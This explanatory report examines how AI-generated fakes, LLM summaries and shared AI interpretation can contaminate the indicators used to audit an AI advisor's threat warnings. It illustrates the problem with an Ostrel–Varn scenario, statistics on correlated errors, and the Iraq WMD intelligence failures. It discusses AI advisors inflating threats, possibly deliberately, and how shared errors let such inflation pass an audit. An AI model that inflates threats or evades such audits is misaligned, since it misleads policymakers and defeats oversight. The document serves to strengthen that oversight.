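# How AI-generated information can contaminate supposedly independent indicators of international tension

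## What is an audit baseline, and why must its indicators be independent?

Governments judge how close they are to conflict with a rival from many kinds of evidence, including newspaper coverage, satellite photographs, diplomatic statements and troop movements. They now make part of that judgment with the help of artificial intelligence. In this report, an AI advisor is an AI system whose threat assessments reach people who decide on security policy. When an AI advisor warns of danger, someone has to check the warning, and the obvious way is to compare it with other signs. A tension indicator is any measure that people take as a sign of how close states are to conflict. The audit baseline is the set of tension indicators against which an auditor compares the advisor's warnings. The comparison is useful only if the indicators do not share the advisor's mistakes or one another's.

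Systems of this kind are already in use. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that they are meant to draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while humans continue to make the important decisions.

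### The auditor's problem

Suppose an advisor rates the risk of a border clash as low for months, then raises it to high within a week. Relations may have deteriorated, or the advisor may be engaging in threat inflation, which means reporting more danger than the evidence supports, whether by mistake or on purpose. The warning reads the same in both cases. Waiting to see what happens rarely settles the question, because a quiet month could follow either an inflated warning or a sound one that led both governments to step back.

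*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives some reason to take inflation by AI advisors seriously. In its simulated nuclear crises, three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played opposing leaders. They sometimes lowered the level of violence, but none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. However, a model that fights hard in a game may still describe a real situation soberly when someone asks it for advice. The result is a reason to audit AI advisors, but it doesn't measure how much they inflate tension.

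A baseline helps the auditor judge whether relations have deteriorated or the advisor has inflated the threat. If relations have deteriorated, the auditor should find evidence that the advisor did not produce, such as reservist call-ups, harsher speeches and volatile markets. Most of this evidence should be missing if the advisor has inflated the threat. The auditor therefore compares how probable the pattern in the other indicators would be under each explanation, and leans towards the one that makes it more probable. The comparison is not conclusive, because a government can prepare an attack in secret, in which case a warning can be sound even though the other indicators look normal.

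Shared errors can make the audit wrong in two ways. An advisor that inflates tension passes the audit when the baseline has the same error, because the baseline rises along with the false warning. The audit can also fail an accurate advisor if the indicators share an error that the advisor doesn't have. For example, if a filtering tool discarded reports from one province, several indicators would stay low while an advisor with access to those reports correctly warned of rising tension.

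### What goes into a baseline

Newspaper-based indices count press coverage. The Geopolitical Risk index, created by the economists Caldara and Iacoviello, counts articles on geopolitical tensions in ten newspapers since 1985, and in three newspapers for a longer series that starts in 1900. Iacoviello's *Geopolitical Risk Index* describes an earlier version, which divides the number of articles containing words from set groups, such as nuclear tensions or war threats, by the total number of articles that month, then scales the result so that the years 2000 to 2009 average 100. Ortiz (2025), in *Geopolitical risk and economic policy uncertainty*, points out that the index measures how often the press mentions danger but not the tone of the coverage. It rests on the assumption that more coverage means more uncertainty.

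Coded event data are records of single incidents, made by researchers or software from reports of clashes or threats, that give the date, place, parties and type of each incident. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is drawn from publicly or commercially available information. Small Wars Journal's *You Can't Spell PAI Without AI* (2025) lists social media, public records, news media, and internet images and videos as examples of such information. Analyst reports draw on material of all these kinds, which someone in a ministry, agency or think tank weighs before writing a judgement.

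An adversary's statements and behaviour, from speeches to mobilisations, are attractive indicators because the auditor's own side does not produce them. Market prices add the views of people with money at risk. *Measuring and hedging geopolitical risk* bases its definition of geopolitical risk on volatility shocks that affect a wide range of financial prices together. That definition may be too broad for an audit because, as V-Lab's *Common Volatility* notes, a natural disaster can cause the same kind of shock.

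Physical sensors such as satellites and radar record events without relying on a person to report them, although someone must still interpret what they record. In *ai and expertise*, Martin, who writes under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as leaders delegating their senses to a service. His examples are recruited sources, satellite photographs and intercepted communications, which are three different ways of learning about an event.

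The list is less varied than it looks. A newspaper index, an event dataset and an OSINT analyst may all depend on the same agency report, and traders and ministry analysts both read the newspapers.

### Independence given the true state of the world

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. The copies agree, but he learns nothing from the comparison. Good indicators should also agree when tension is real, however, because they all track the same thing, so correlation alone is no reason for an auditor to distrust them.

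The condition that matters is about errors. Two indicators are independent if, given the true state of the world, knowing the error in one is no help in guessing the error in the other. Write *S* for the true level of tension, and let two indicators read *X*₁ = *S* + *e*₁ and *X*₂ = *S* + *e*₂, where the *e*'s are their errors. Independence then requires

P(*e*₁, *e*₂ | *S*) = P(*e*₁ | *S*) × P(*e*₂ | *S*).

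If, to keep things simple, the errors are also uncorrelated with *S*, the covariance of the two readings splits into two parts:

Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) = Var(*S*) + Cov(*e*₁, *e*₂).

Var(*S*) is the agreement that arises because both indicators follow real tension, and a useful baseline has a lot of it. Cov(*e*₁, *e*₂) is shared error and should be zero. An auditor who has only the two curves sees the sum of these terms and cannot separate them.

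The phrase "given the true state" comes from the study of juries and expert panels. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury theorems* that if guilt is easier to detect than innocence, jurors will tend to be right together and wrong together even if they never speak to one another, because their verdicts all depend on the same truth. Holding the truth fixed removes that source of correlation. Any remaining correlation must have some other common cause, such as a misleading exhibit that every juror has seen or an overheated courtroom. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) add communication between group members as another cause and call strict independence unrealistic for most groups.

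Holding the common causes fixed as well makes the jurors' remaining errors independent again, but Dietrich and Spiekermann show that where the exhibit misleads, each juror is then more likely to be wrong than right. In their example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Likewise, an auditor may treat five baseline indicators as independent *given* the news feed they all use, but if the feed carries a fabricated battle, all five will probably be wrong. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically less than 1.

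Even a careful reading of reports may not show whether they are independent. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default, one from its audited accounts, another from bank payment data and another from interviews with suppliers. Three other analysts give different, detailed arguments for the same prediction, but all took it from one credit-rating report. Both groups may produce the same vote with the same confidence. Bara proves that no method that uses only the reports can in general tell such cases apart. The auditor therefore needs to know each report's root source, the first observation, document or statement from which it descends.

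Engineers met this problem in systems with back-up parts. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) defines the term as the failure of two or more components in the same manner through a single event or cause. Under the related heading of common cause failure, the International Electrotechnical Commission notes that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. Two pumps on one power line are a textbook example. A baseline is also a redundant system, and it suffers a common-mode failure when a single cause makes several indicators wrong together.

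Contamination is an AI-related error shared by two or more indicators. A fake photograph that misleads one OSINT analyst and goes no further is an ordinary error, which the rest of the baseline can expose. If ten newspapers reprint a reporter's mistake, the shared error does the same harm as contamination, but the term does not cover it because AI was not involved.

### Four places where a shared AI error can enter

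An AI-related error can enter through the source material, its selection and rewriting, its interpretation, or readers' reactions to it. A hypothetical incident on the border between two fictional states, Ostrel and Varn, passes through all four. On a Monday night, a patrol from Varn strays across a shallow river. Ostrel's guards shout at it, and it goes back without anyone firing.

**Source material.** By morning, an AI-generated video of the patrol shooting at the guard post is circulating. A local news site embeds it and an OSINT group pins it to a map, so two indicators now include the same shooting, which never happened. Small Wars Journal describes real cases from the escalation between Iran and Israel, including false clips of missile strikes on Tel Aviv and AI videos of protests in Tehran. Official sources on both sides shared some of the fakes.

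**Selection and rewriting.** The national newspapers have no reporter at the river, so they use a feed of translated summaries written by a language model. The model leaves out the local site's remark that it could not confirm the video. The newspapers publish fourteen articles, all worded differently. The newspaper index counts all fourteen, and the event-coding software records an armed clash, possibly more than once because the wording varies. The index and the event data would have risen in the same way without a false video if the local site had described the night accurately and the summary had changed "confrontation" to "exchange of fire".

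Bara describes how summary, translation and critique can turn one source into versions that appear unrelated. A single system can also select material for many readers. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports an intrusion into a system that several US intelligence agencies use for open-source analysis. There is no report that the hackers planted anything, but one altered item in such a system could reach several agencies at once.

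Indicators can also agree because they share an error of interpretation. Suppose Varn's government has so far made no comment, and a defence analyst in Ostrel, a think tank and the AI advisor each ask the same AI model what the silence means. The model interprets it as a sign of preparation, and the minister receives three assessments that appear to agree. This can happen without fake content or a careless summary, and every fact in the reports could be correct. The conditions for this error exist outside the example. During the Iran–Israel escalation, some AI platforms insisted that fake content was real, according to Small Wars Journal, and tools that read text on a large scale now help to build tension indices as well as draft analysts' reports.

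**Reaction.** Ostrel puts a brigade on alert, and traders sell Ostrel's currency. Varn's commanders see the alert and move vehicles to the river, and a satellite photographs the vehicles. The image is accurate because the vehicles are really there.

Reaction is the hardest of these for an auditor to handle because it changes the level of tension that the indicators measure. On Friday tension is high, and the indicators correctly show it. The advisor's warning on Tuesday was still inflated, because the evidence available then did not support it. An auditor who compares Tuesday's warning with Friday's satellite picture will mistake a consequence of the false alarm for confirmation of it. The auditor therefore has to set the date for which the true level of tension is assessed, and check which indicators moved before anyone could have acted on the warning.

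It is uncertain how strong this effect is in real crises. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it somewhat likely, based on expert opinion rather than measurement, that AI-generated disinformation will weaken governments' capacity to calm a crisis. It also allows that AI tools for early warning and communication could offset or even reverse the damage.

By the end of the week the auditor has seven indicators of rising tension: a newspaper index, event data, OSINT, analyst reports, market prices, the adversary's behaviour and a satellite image. All of them trace back to one patrol that went home. A test for forged video would catch the error if it began with the fake clip, but not if it began with a summary or with the model's interpretation of a silence.

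### Accident and deliberate seeding

The argument so far does not depend on who made the video or why. Varn's enemies might have made it to start a war, or a teenager might have made it for amusement. Seeding means placing material, deliberately or not, where several indicators will pick it up. Small Wars Journal notes that some AI-generated content is only entertainment, and Bara similarly notes that reports can multiply through an attack or through honest retransmission.

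The motives of whoever caused the errors do not change the result for the baseline, because independence is defined only in terms of the errors and the true state of the world. If the same false shot appears in two indicators, their errors move together, and the auditor counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

A hostile intelligence service can time deliberate contamination for the week of a summit and target the ten newspapers that an index counts. But accidental contamination is not necessarily milder. A hoax ends when someone exposes it, whereas an AI reader that several offices share, if biased towards alarm, will repeat that bias in all of them in each new crisis.

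## How much is agreement worth when indicators share an input?

To check a warning against a baseline, an auditor looks for a gap between the two. Suppose the AI advisor and the baseline both put tension on a scale from 0 to 100. Let *T* be the true level of tension (the *S* of the earlier formulas), *b* the advisor's bias, and λ the share of that bias that the baseline inherits, for instance because both depend on the same news feed. The advisor's reading *A* and the baseline's reading *B* are then

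*A* = *T* + *b* + noise,

*B* = *T* + λ*b* + noise,

and the gap between them is

*A* − *B* = (1 − λ)*b* + noise.

The subtraction removes *T*, so an auditor can run the comparison without knowing the true level of tension. Unfortunately, the subtraction also removes the shared part of the bias.

Suppose the advisor inflates tension by 20 points, and the auditor raises an alarm when the gap between the advisor's figure and the baseline exceeds 10. With a clean baseline (λ = 0), the gap is 20 and the alarm goes off. At λ = 0.9, the baseline rises by 18 points, so the gap is only 2 and the baseline seems to confirm the warning. To set off the alarm, the advisor would then have to inflate tension by more than 100 points, which is more than the whole scale.

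Noise makes the auditor's task a little harder. If the noise in the gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, an unbiased advisor sets off the alarm about 2% of the time. An advisor that inflates by 20 points sets it off about 98% of the time against a clean baseline, but only about 5% of the time at λ = 0.9. The auditor could lower the threshold to 1, but then the unbiased advisor would set off the alarm about 40% of the time.

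Collecting more readings reduces the noise but doesn't reveal how much bias the advisor and the baseline share. Suppose that, over many readings, the advisor averages 70 and the baseline 68. True tension may be 50, with the advisor biased upwards by 20 and the baseline inheriting nine tenths of that bias. It may also be 68, with the advisor biased upwards by 2 and the baseline unbiased. More readings can't distinguish these cases unless the auditor also knows the indicators' root sources. The equation assumes that the baseline inherits the bias immediately. If a newspaper index takes a week to follow the advisor upwards, a gap opens between them for that week and then closes.

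Averaging several indicators into one baseline can also hide an unbiased one. If four of five indicators inherit the whole bias and the other inherits none, the average has λ = 0.8, and the gap between the advisor and the average is 4, compared with 20 for the unbiased indicator alone.

### Five high readings from one cause

An auditor can also ignore the size of the readings and count how many indicators agree with the warning. Bayes' rule gives the value of that agreement. In an illustrative example, the auditor puts the probability of real danger at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, before looking at the baseline. Each of five indicators in the example reads "high" with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not.

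If the indicators are independent, each high reading multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8/0.1 = 8. Five high readings multiply the odds by 8⁵ = 32,768, which raises the probability of danger to 99.9%.

Now suppose that a common event, such as a fabricated video in a feed that all five use, turns every indicator high whatever the truth, and that it happens with probability 2%. The probabilities of five high readings become

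P(five high | danger) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.341,

P(five high | no danger) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.020.

The ratio of these numbers, the likelihood ratio, is about 17 instead of 32,768, so the probability of danger is only about 47%. Five independent false alarms would coincide once in 100,000 quiet periods. The event common to all five indicators occurs once in 50 quiet periods, so it accounts for almost every case in which all five give a false alarm.

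More indicators make things worse after a point:

| Indicators, all reading "high" | Probability of danger if independent | With a 2% common event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 26% |
| 2 | 77% | 53% |
| 3 | 96% | 57% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 25% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 8% |

Ten unanimous high indicators are slightly weaker evidence of danger than one high indicator. Each indicator misses a fifth of real dangers, so all ten would detect a real danger only about 11% of the time, whereas the common event turns all ten high every time. Unanimity is therefore more typical of the common event than of danger.

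Better indicators would stop the decline, but unanimity could still raise the probability of danger from 5% to at most about 72%, however many indicators the auditor adds and however accurate they are. The probability of unanimity is at most 1 when there is danger and at least 0.02 when there is none, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.02 = 50.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect for police line-ups. They took error rates from an experiment with simulated crimes, in which witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time and, by the team's estimate, picked an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then assumed that a few line-ups are badly run and go undetected, and that each witness in them chooses the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1% of line-ups fail this way and half of all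 suspects are guilty, confidence in guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 fails, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

These results depend on how tests behave when they fail. Gunn and colleagues assume that a failed test responds identically to guilt and innocence. If it still distinguishes them slightly, confidence dips and then climbs again as results accumulate, because enough weak tests eventually settle the question. The same would hold if contaminated indicators still responded somewhat to real events. A common event may also be more frequent when danger is real, since a government that plans an attack has reasons to spread false stories beforehand. Unanimity would then retain some value however many indicators agreed. The ceiling of 50 would not change, because it depends only on how often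 the event happens *without* danger.

Gunn and colleagues connect their result to an old rule of Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom every judge had condemned. In the example of the five indicators, unanimity also weakens the case for danger. The probability of danger is about 98% with four high readings and one low, but 47% with five high, because the common event would have turned all five high and a low reading rules it out. This example is extreme because it assumes that the common event always turns every indicator high. If the event turns each indicator high with probability 0.9, the figures are about 75% with one low reading and 60% with none.

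### The effective number of sources

The common event is all or nothing. Most shared errors are partial, and correlation is the usual way to describe them. Suppose *n* indicators have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of their average has variance

(1/*n*²) × [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*.

Independent indicators would have σ²/*m* for some number *m*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of sources, which is how many truly independent sources would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand:

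*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

The effective number *m* is *n* when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, and the error variance of the average falls toward ρσ² but never below it. If ρ is 0.5, any number of indicators is worth at most two independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, developed this way of counting for decision-makers who consult several experts, and found that the upper bounds on precision tend to be "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising that an additional expert whose views correlate with those of the existing experts usually adds very little. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled agreement between judges and found that correlation among the cues they rely on plays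 a central role. In a baseline, the cues are the reports and images that the indicators take in.

Economic forecasting shows how small the effective number can be. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023, which averaged 38 participants per quarter. For forecasts one quarter ahead, they estimated an error correlation of about 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. By the formula, 38 forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones on growth and 1.7 on inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts cuts the mean squared error to 84% of a single forecaster's, but averaging fifteen cuts it only to about 82%.

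These correlations probably overstate the effect of shared sources alone. Forecasters predict the future, so an unforeseeable pandemic makes all 38 wrong together even if they have never seen the same data. Tension indicators mostly describe the present. The timing of the errors should still worry an auditor, because they moved together at turning points, and the start of a crisis is also a turning point. Diebold and colleagues found that forecasters tended to predict too much growth as the economy entered a recession.

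In any real baseline, some pairs of indicators will be more correlated than others. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula still holds for a simple average of such unequal indicators, provided that ρ is the average covariance divided by the average variance. However, a simple average may no longer be the best one. Take five indicators whose errors all have a pairwise correlation of 0.9. Their effective number is 1.09, and adding five more of the same kind raises it only to 1.10. Replacing one of the original five with an independent indicator raises it to 1.58 in a simple average. With the best weights it reaches 2.08, and the independent indicator then gets nearly as much weight as the other four together.

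An auditor who relies on ρ alone can still be badly wrong, because correlation averages over ordinary days and rare disasters. In the example with the 2% common event, two indicators have a correlation of only about 0.15 when there is no danger, so by the formula five indicators are worth about three. Three independent indicators that all read high would imply a 96% probability of danger, but the correct probability when all five read high is 47%. The effective number measures typical error well, but it can greatly understate the damage from a rare event that makes every indicator wrong at once.

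### Counting root faults

Correlations can miss rare shared failures, so it also helps to ask how few faults it would take for the baseline to support a false warning. He and Yu (2026) give a way to count them in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, a preprint on groups of AI agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems. They list possible root faults, such as a stale database or a corrupted document, and trace which agents each fault can reach. Those agents form the fault's "fault domain". The "structural cut" is the smallest number of root faults that can together reach enough agents to decide the vote. If a change needs three approvals out of five, and one stale data source feeds three of the agents, the cut is 1.

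The method also works for an audit in which the auditor accepts a warning when enough indicators read high. Suppose the rule is three out of five, and the five are a newspaper index, event data, an analyst report, a satellite image and a market price. One translated news feed reaches the index, the event data and the analyst, so a single fault in the feed can cause a false alarm and the cut is 1. If the border guards' own logs replace the event data, the feed reaches only two indicators. A false alarm then needs a second fault elsewhere, so the cut is 2. If the auditor later learns that traders follow the same feed, it reaches three indicators again and the cut returns to 1. He and Yu prove that discovering common ancestry can never raise the cut, though it may leave it unchanged, so an auditor who knows little about the sources will tend to overrate the baseline.

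Adding indicators while the threshold stays at three does not protect against false warnings. Any three indicators that could trigger a warning before still can, and the same faults can still affect them. The new indicators only create more groups of three that could produce a false warning. Even a baseline of a hundred indicators can have a cut of 1, meaning that a single fault could cause a false warning. To raise the cut, the auditor has to either require more high readings or replace indicators that share a source.

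Requiring four high readings instead of three raises the cut of the original five indicators from 1 to 2, but it also makes real danger easier to miss. If each indicator detects real danger with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that enough of them read high when danger is real falls from 94% to 74%. Two low readings are then enough to dismiss an accurate warning, so one faulty filter that feeds two indicators can suppress it. He and Yu's software blocks the change when a vote fails, which is usually safe for a database, but dismissing a warning of attack is not safe in the same way.

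Under certain assumptions, the cut guarantees that at least that many root faults must occur before the group can approve an unsafe action. He and Yu assume that approving an unsafe action always counts as a wrong judgement, that every wrong approval traces back to a listed fault that has actually occurred, and that the dependency map omits no real path. In an audit, a complete map is the hardest of these requirements to meet. A fabricated origin for a document would make two dependent indicators look separate, and the calculated cut would then be too high. The cut also does not measure how probable the faults are, so a baseline with a cut of 2 is unreliable if both faults happen every month.

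So far, there is little evidence for the method beyond its proofs. In He and Yu's simulation, three reviewers voted by a two-out-of-three rule while a fault corrupted one source of evidence. When all three relied on the corrupted source, they approved unsafe actions in 97.3% of trials if they shared one model and 96.8% if they had three different ones. Reviewers with one model but separate evidence approved unsafe actions in 6.7% of trials. However, the simulated reviewers were random-number generators with preset error rates, and the comparison did not test faults in a shared model. It therefore confirms the arithmetic of shared evidence, but whether real AI models make the same mistakes still has to be measured. In *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), He and Yu treat different models, prompts and providers as possible ways to reduce correlation, not as proof that it has fallen. They argue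 that more agents help only if they make it measurably less likely that many will be wrong in the same direction.

### Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

Even indicators that share no feed, model or author can fail together. Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system adopts the majority's answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. For decades it was expensive, since *N* programs cost roughly *N* times as much as one, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with it again. AI assessments are also cheap to multiply, so it is tempting to request ten when one would be enough.

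Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this hope directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

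The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the conclusion that, for the problem the students programmed, the model of independent errors can be rejected at the 99% confidence level. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. The experiment shows that separate authorship is not enough to make failures independent, though one student exercise cannot show how strong the effect is elsewhere.

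Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already built a model that accounts for such results. Its key idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that some inputs are more difficult than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

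E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

An engineer who assumed independence would predict (E[θ])² from the average failure rate. The full expression adds Var(θ), the variance of difficulty, so the prediction is correct only if every input is equally difficult.

Analysts who judge border incidents can make the same mistake without talking to one another or using the same source, because an ambiguous event, such as a night exercise that looks like a mobilisation, can mislead all of them. Suppose 10% of harmless incidents are ambiguous, and each analyst independently mistakes half of those for attacks but never misjudges the rest. Each analyst is then wrong about 5% of harmless incidents. If their errors were independent across all harmless incidents, two analysts would both be wrong in 0.25% of cases, but the correct figure is 2.5%. For five analysts, assuming independence underestimates the chance that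 all are wrong by a factor of 10,000.

Knight and Leveson found similar evidence when they asked their students which parts of the problem were hardest, and the answers were surprisingly alike. For a baseline, this means that removing every shared feed and model would still leave some shared error, concentrated in the incidents that are hardest to interpret. Redundancy can still be worthwhile. Eckhardt and Lee give a condition under which several versions are better than one, and an auditor is often better off with five imperfect indicators than with only one.

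How much better off is hard to establish from experience. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independent failure at the very low failure rates that life-critical software demands. An auditor faces a similar obstacle. In the example with five indicators, unanimity would raise the probability of danger from 5% to 95% only if the common event happened in fewer than about one in 1,100 periods without danger. To claim that with 95% confidence, the auditor would need roughly 3,300 such periods in a row without an occurrence. If each period lasted a week, this would take more than sixty years, during which the feeds and the AI models would have to stay the same.

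## How did shared sources produce false corroboration before AI?

Before the 2003 Iraq war, American officials read many reports on Iraq's weapons that seemed to confirm one another but came from very few sources. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, in which one claim arrives by several routes and people mistake the repetition for corroboration. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), from an official inquiry into American intelligence failures, describes how this can happen between allies. Several services unknowingly rely on the same source, share their reports without identifying him, and then find that they agree. The Commission considered such sharing one reason Western services had seemed unanimous about the threat from Iraq.

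### The Niger documents

In 2001 and 2002 a former Italian spy, Rocco Martino, tried to sell a file of forged papers about a deal for Niger to supply Iraq with yellowcake, a lightly refined uranium ore. The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* follows the papers' content through several governments and concludes that a series of seemingly independent reports came from this one file.

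The CIA initially had only a foreign intelligence service's account of the papers, not the papers themselves. It passed that account on in a report of 15 October 2001 and a more detailed one of 5 February 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The February report gave what it called the verbatim text of the agreement. A week later the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued its own report that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year. To a reader in Washington, the foreign service, the CIA and the DIA could now look like three separate sources.

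Some analysts were impressed that the text matched earlier intelligence about a February 1999 trip to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican. But the trip was weak evidence for the contract, because a forger who knew about the trip had good reason to build a story around it.

Attempts to check the story also helped it spread. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to ask about a reported sale of 500 tons of yellowcake to Iraq. The details in his instructions appear to have come from the forged agreement. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but mentioned a 1999 Iraqi delegation that wanted to expand "commercial relations", which he had taken to mean yellowcake sales. The CIA thought that Wilson's report supported the story, while the State Department's intelligence bureau thought that it supported the bureau's doubts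 about the sale.

The CIA also asked French intelligence for help in mid-2002. The French noticed that the CIA's questions matched papers that Martino had offered one of their officers for $100,000. Their technicians had examined the papers and recognised at once that they were forged.

Martino had offered the papers to an Italian journalist, who took copies to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. The State Department's bureau soon warned other agencies that it seriously doubted the papers were authentic. The WMD Commission found that the CIA's weapons analysts obtained copies only months later, and meanwhile answered policymakers' questions from the old reports without mentioning the doubts. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Africa. Paul Pillar, a senior intelligence officer at the time, told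 the Los Angeles Times that the White House cited the British because the CIA would not vouch for the claim.

A businessman's tip also seemed to confirm Martino's file, though he may have had no connection to it. He telephoned a US Navy investigator in Marseille and said that barrels of yellowcake from Niger were waiting for Iraq in a warehouse in Benin. An American attaché went there in December 2002 and saw what looked like bales of cotton, but the DIA was still citing the Navy's report the following June.

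The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) received copies of the papers in February 2003. Jacques Baute, who headed its Iraq nuclear verification office, used Google to check a reference in a letter supposedly written by Niger's president in 2000. The letter cited the constitution of 1965, but a newspaper article showed that Niger had changed its constitution in 1999. His staff then found forged signatures, wrong official titles and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA had noticed the wrong weekday a year earlier but had not withdrawn its reports. On 7 March the IAEA's director told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic, and in April the CIA recalled its three reports.

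### Did Britain have separate evidence?

The British government never withdrew its claim, and an official inquiry under Lord Butler, a retired civil servant, supported it in 2004. According to the inquiry's conclusions, printed in Fox News' *Raw Data*, Britain had intelligence from "several different sources" that Iraqi officials visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium. The inquiry found this credible because uranium made up almost three quarters of Niger's exports. It added that the forged documents were not available to Britain when it made its assessment. Butler also mentioned separate intelligence about Iraqi inquiries in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

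Britain's position is easier to defend because it had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that a sale was always highly improbable, and the State Department's analysts calculated that delivery would have required 25 large trucks to travel at least 1,000 miles to the sea. Those are good reasons to doubt a delivery, but an Iraqi official could still have asked for uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* reports that the US Senate Intelligence Committee also judged that the CIA's statement about uranium had been reasonable when the agency made it, although the evidence later proved weak.

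However, a government can absorb the content of a forgery without seeing the document, as the CIA had done. Martino later claimed that Italy's intelligence service had sent the file to the British, but Italian authorities denied any part in forging or spreading it. Britain refused to show its raw intelligence to the CIA, and told the IAEA that it couldn't share material that came from another government. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the CIA-led team that searched for weapons, found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. Without access to Britain's sources, outsiders can't tell whether its claim rested on the forgeries or on independent evidence.

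### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi who arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans passed his statements to the DIA, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, but the CIA had only the DIA's translations of German texts (Prados, 2007, *The Record on Curveball*).

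American agencies had previously judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 their joint National Intelligence Estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq did have them, and attributed the information about mobile plants to multiple sources. The WMD Commission found that there were three sources besides Curveball, each with one report. American officials had declared one of the three a fabricator before the estimate, and another recanted a year after it. If the errors in Curveball's hundred reports had a correlation close to 1, the reports together were worth about one independent source. Secretary of State Colin Powell nevertheless told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that other sources had corroborated Curveball's account.

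Repetition made the evidence look even broader. The Commission criticised the president's daily briefings for a "drumbeat of repetition" that gave the impression of many corroborating reports. When a senior reader asked a follow-up question, the answer often became another briefing item, so questions about a topic increased the reporting on it. (Similarly, officers abroad in the Soviet warning programme RYaN reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them.) Curveball even influenced judgements on chemical weapons, though he claimed no inside knowledge of them. One analyst told the Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on the confidence about biological ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

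Many people doubted him. An American official who met him in May 2000 thought he had a hangover, and was surprised that he spoke excellent English because the Germans had said he spoke none. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile plants used. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said.

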